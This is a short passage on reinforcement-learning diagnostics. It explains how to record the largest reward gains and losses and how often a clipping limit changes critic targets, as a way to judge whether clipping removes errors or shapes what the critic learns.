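These records needn't take much space. For a million rewards, the rule Vehtari and colleagues use to choose the tail size would keep the 3,000 largest gains and the 3,000 largest losses. The most informative single number may be how often a limit was applied. If clipping changes one target in 100,000, it is probably removing occasional errors, but if it changes one in five, the limit is largely determining what the critic learns.
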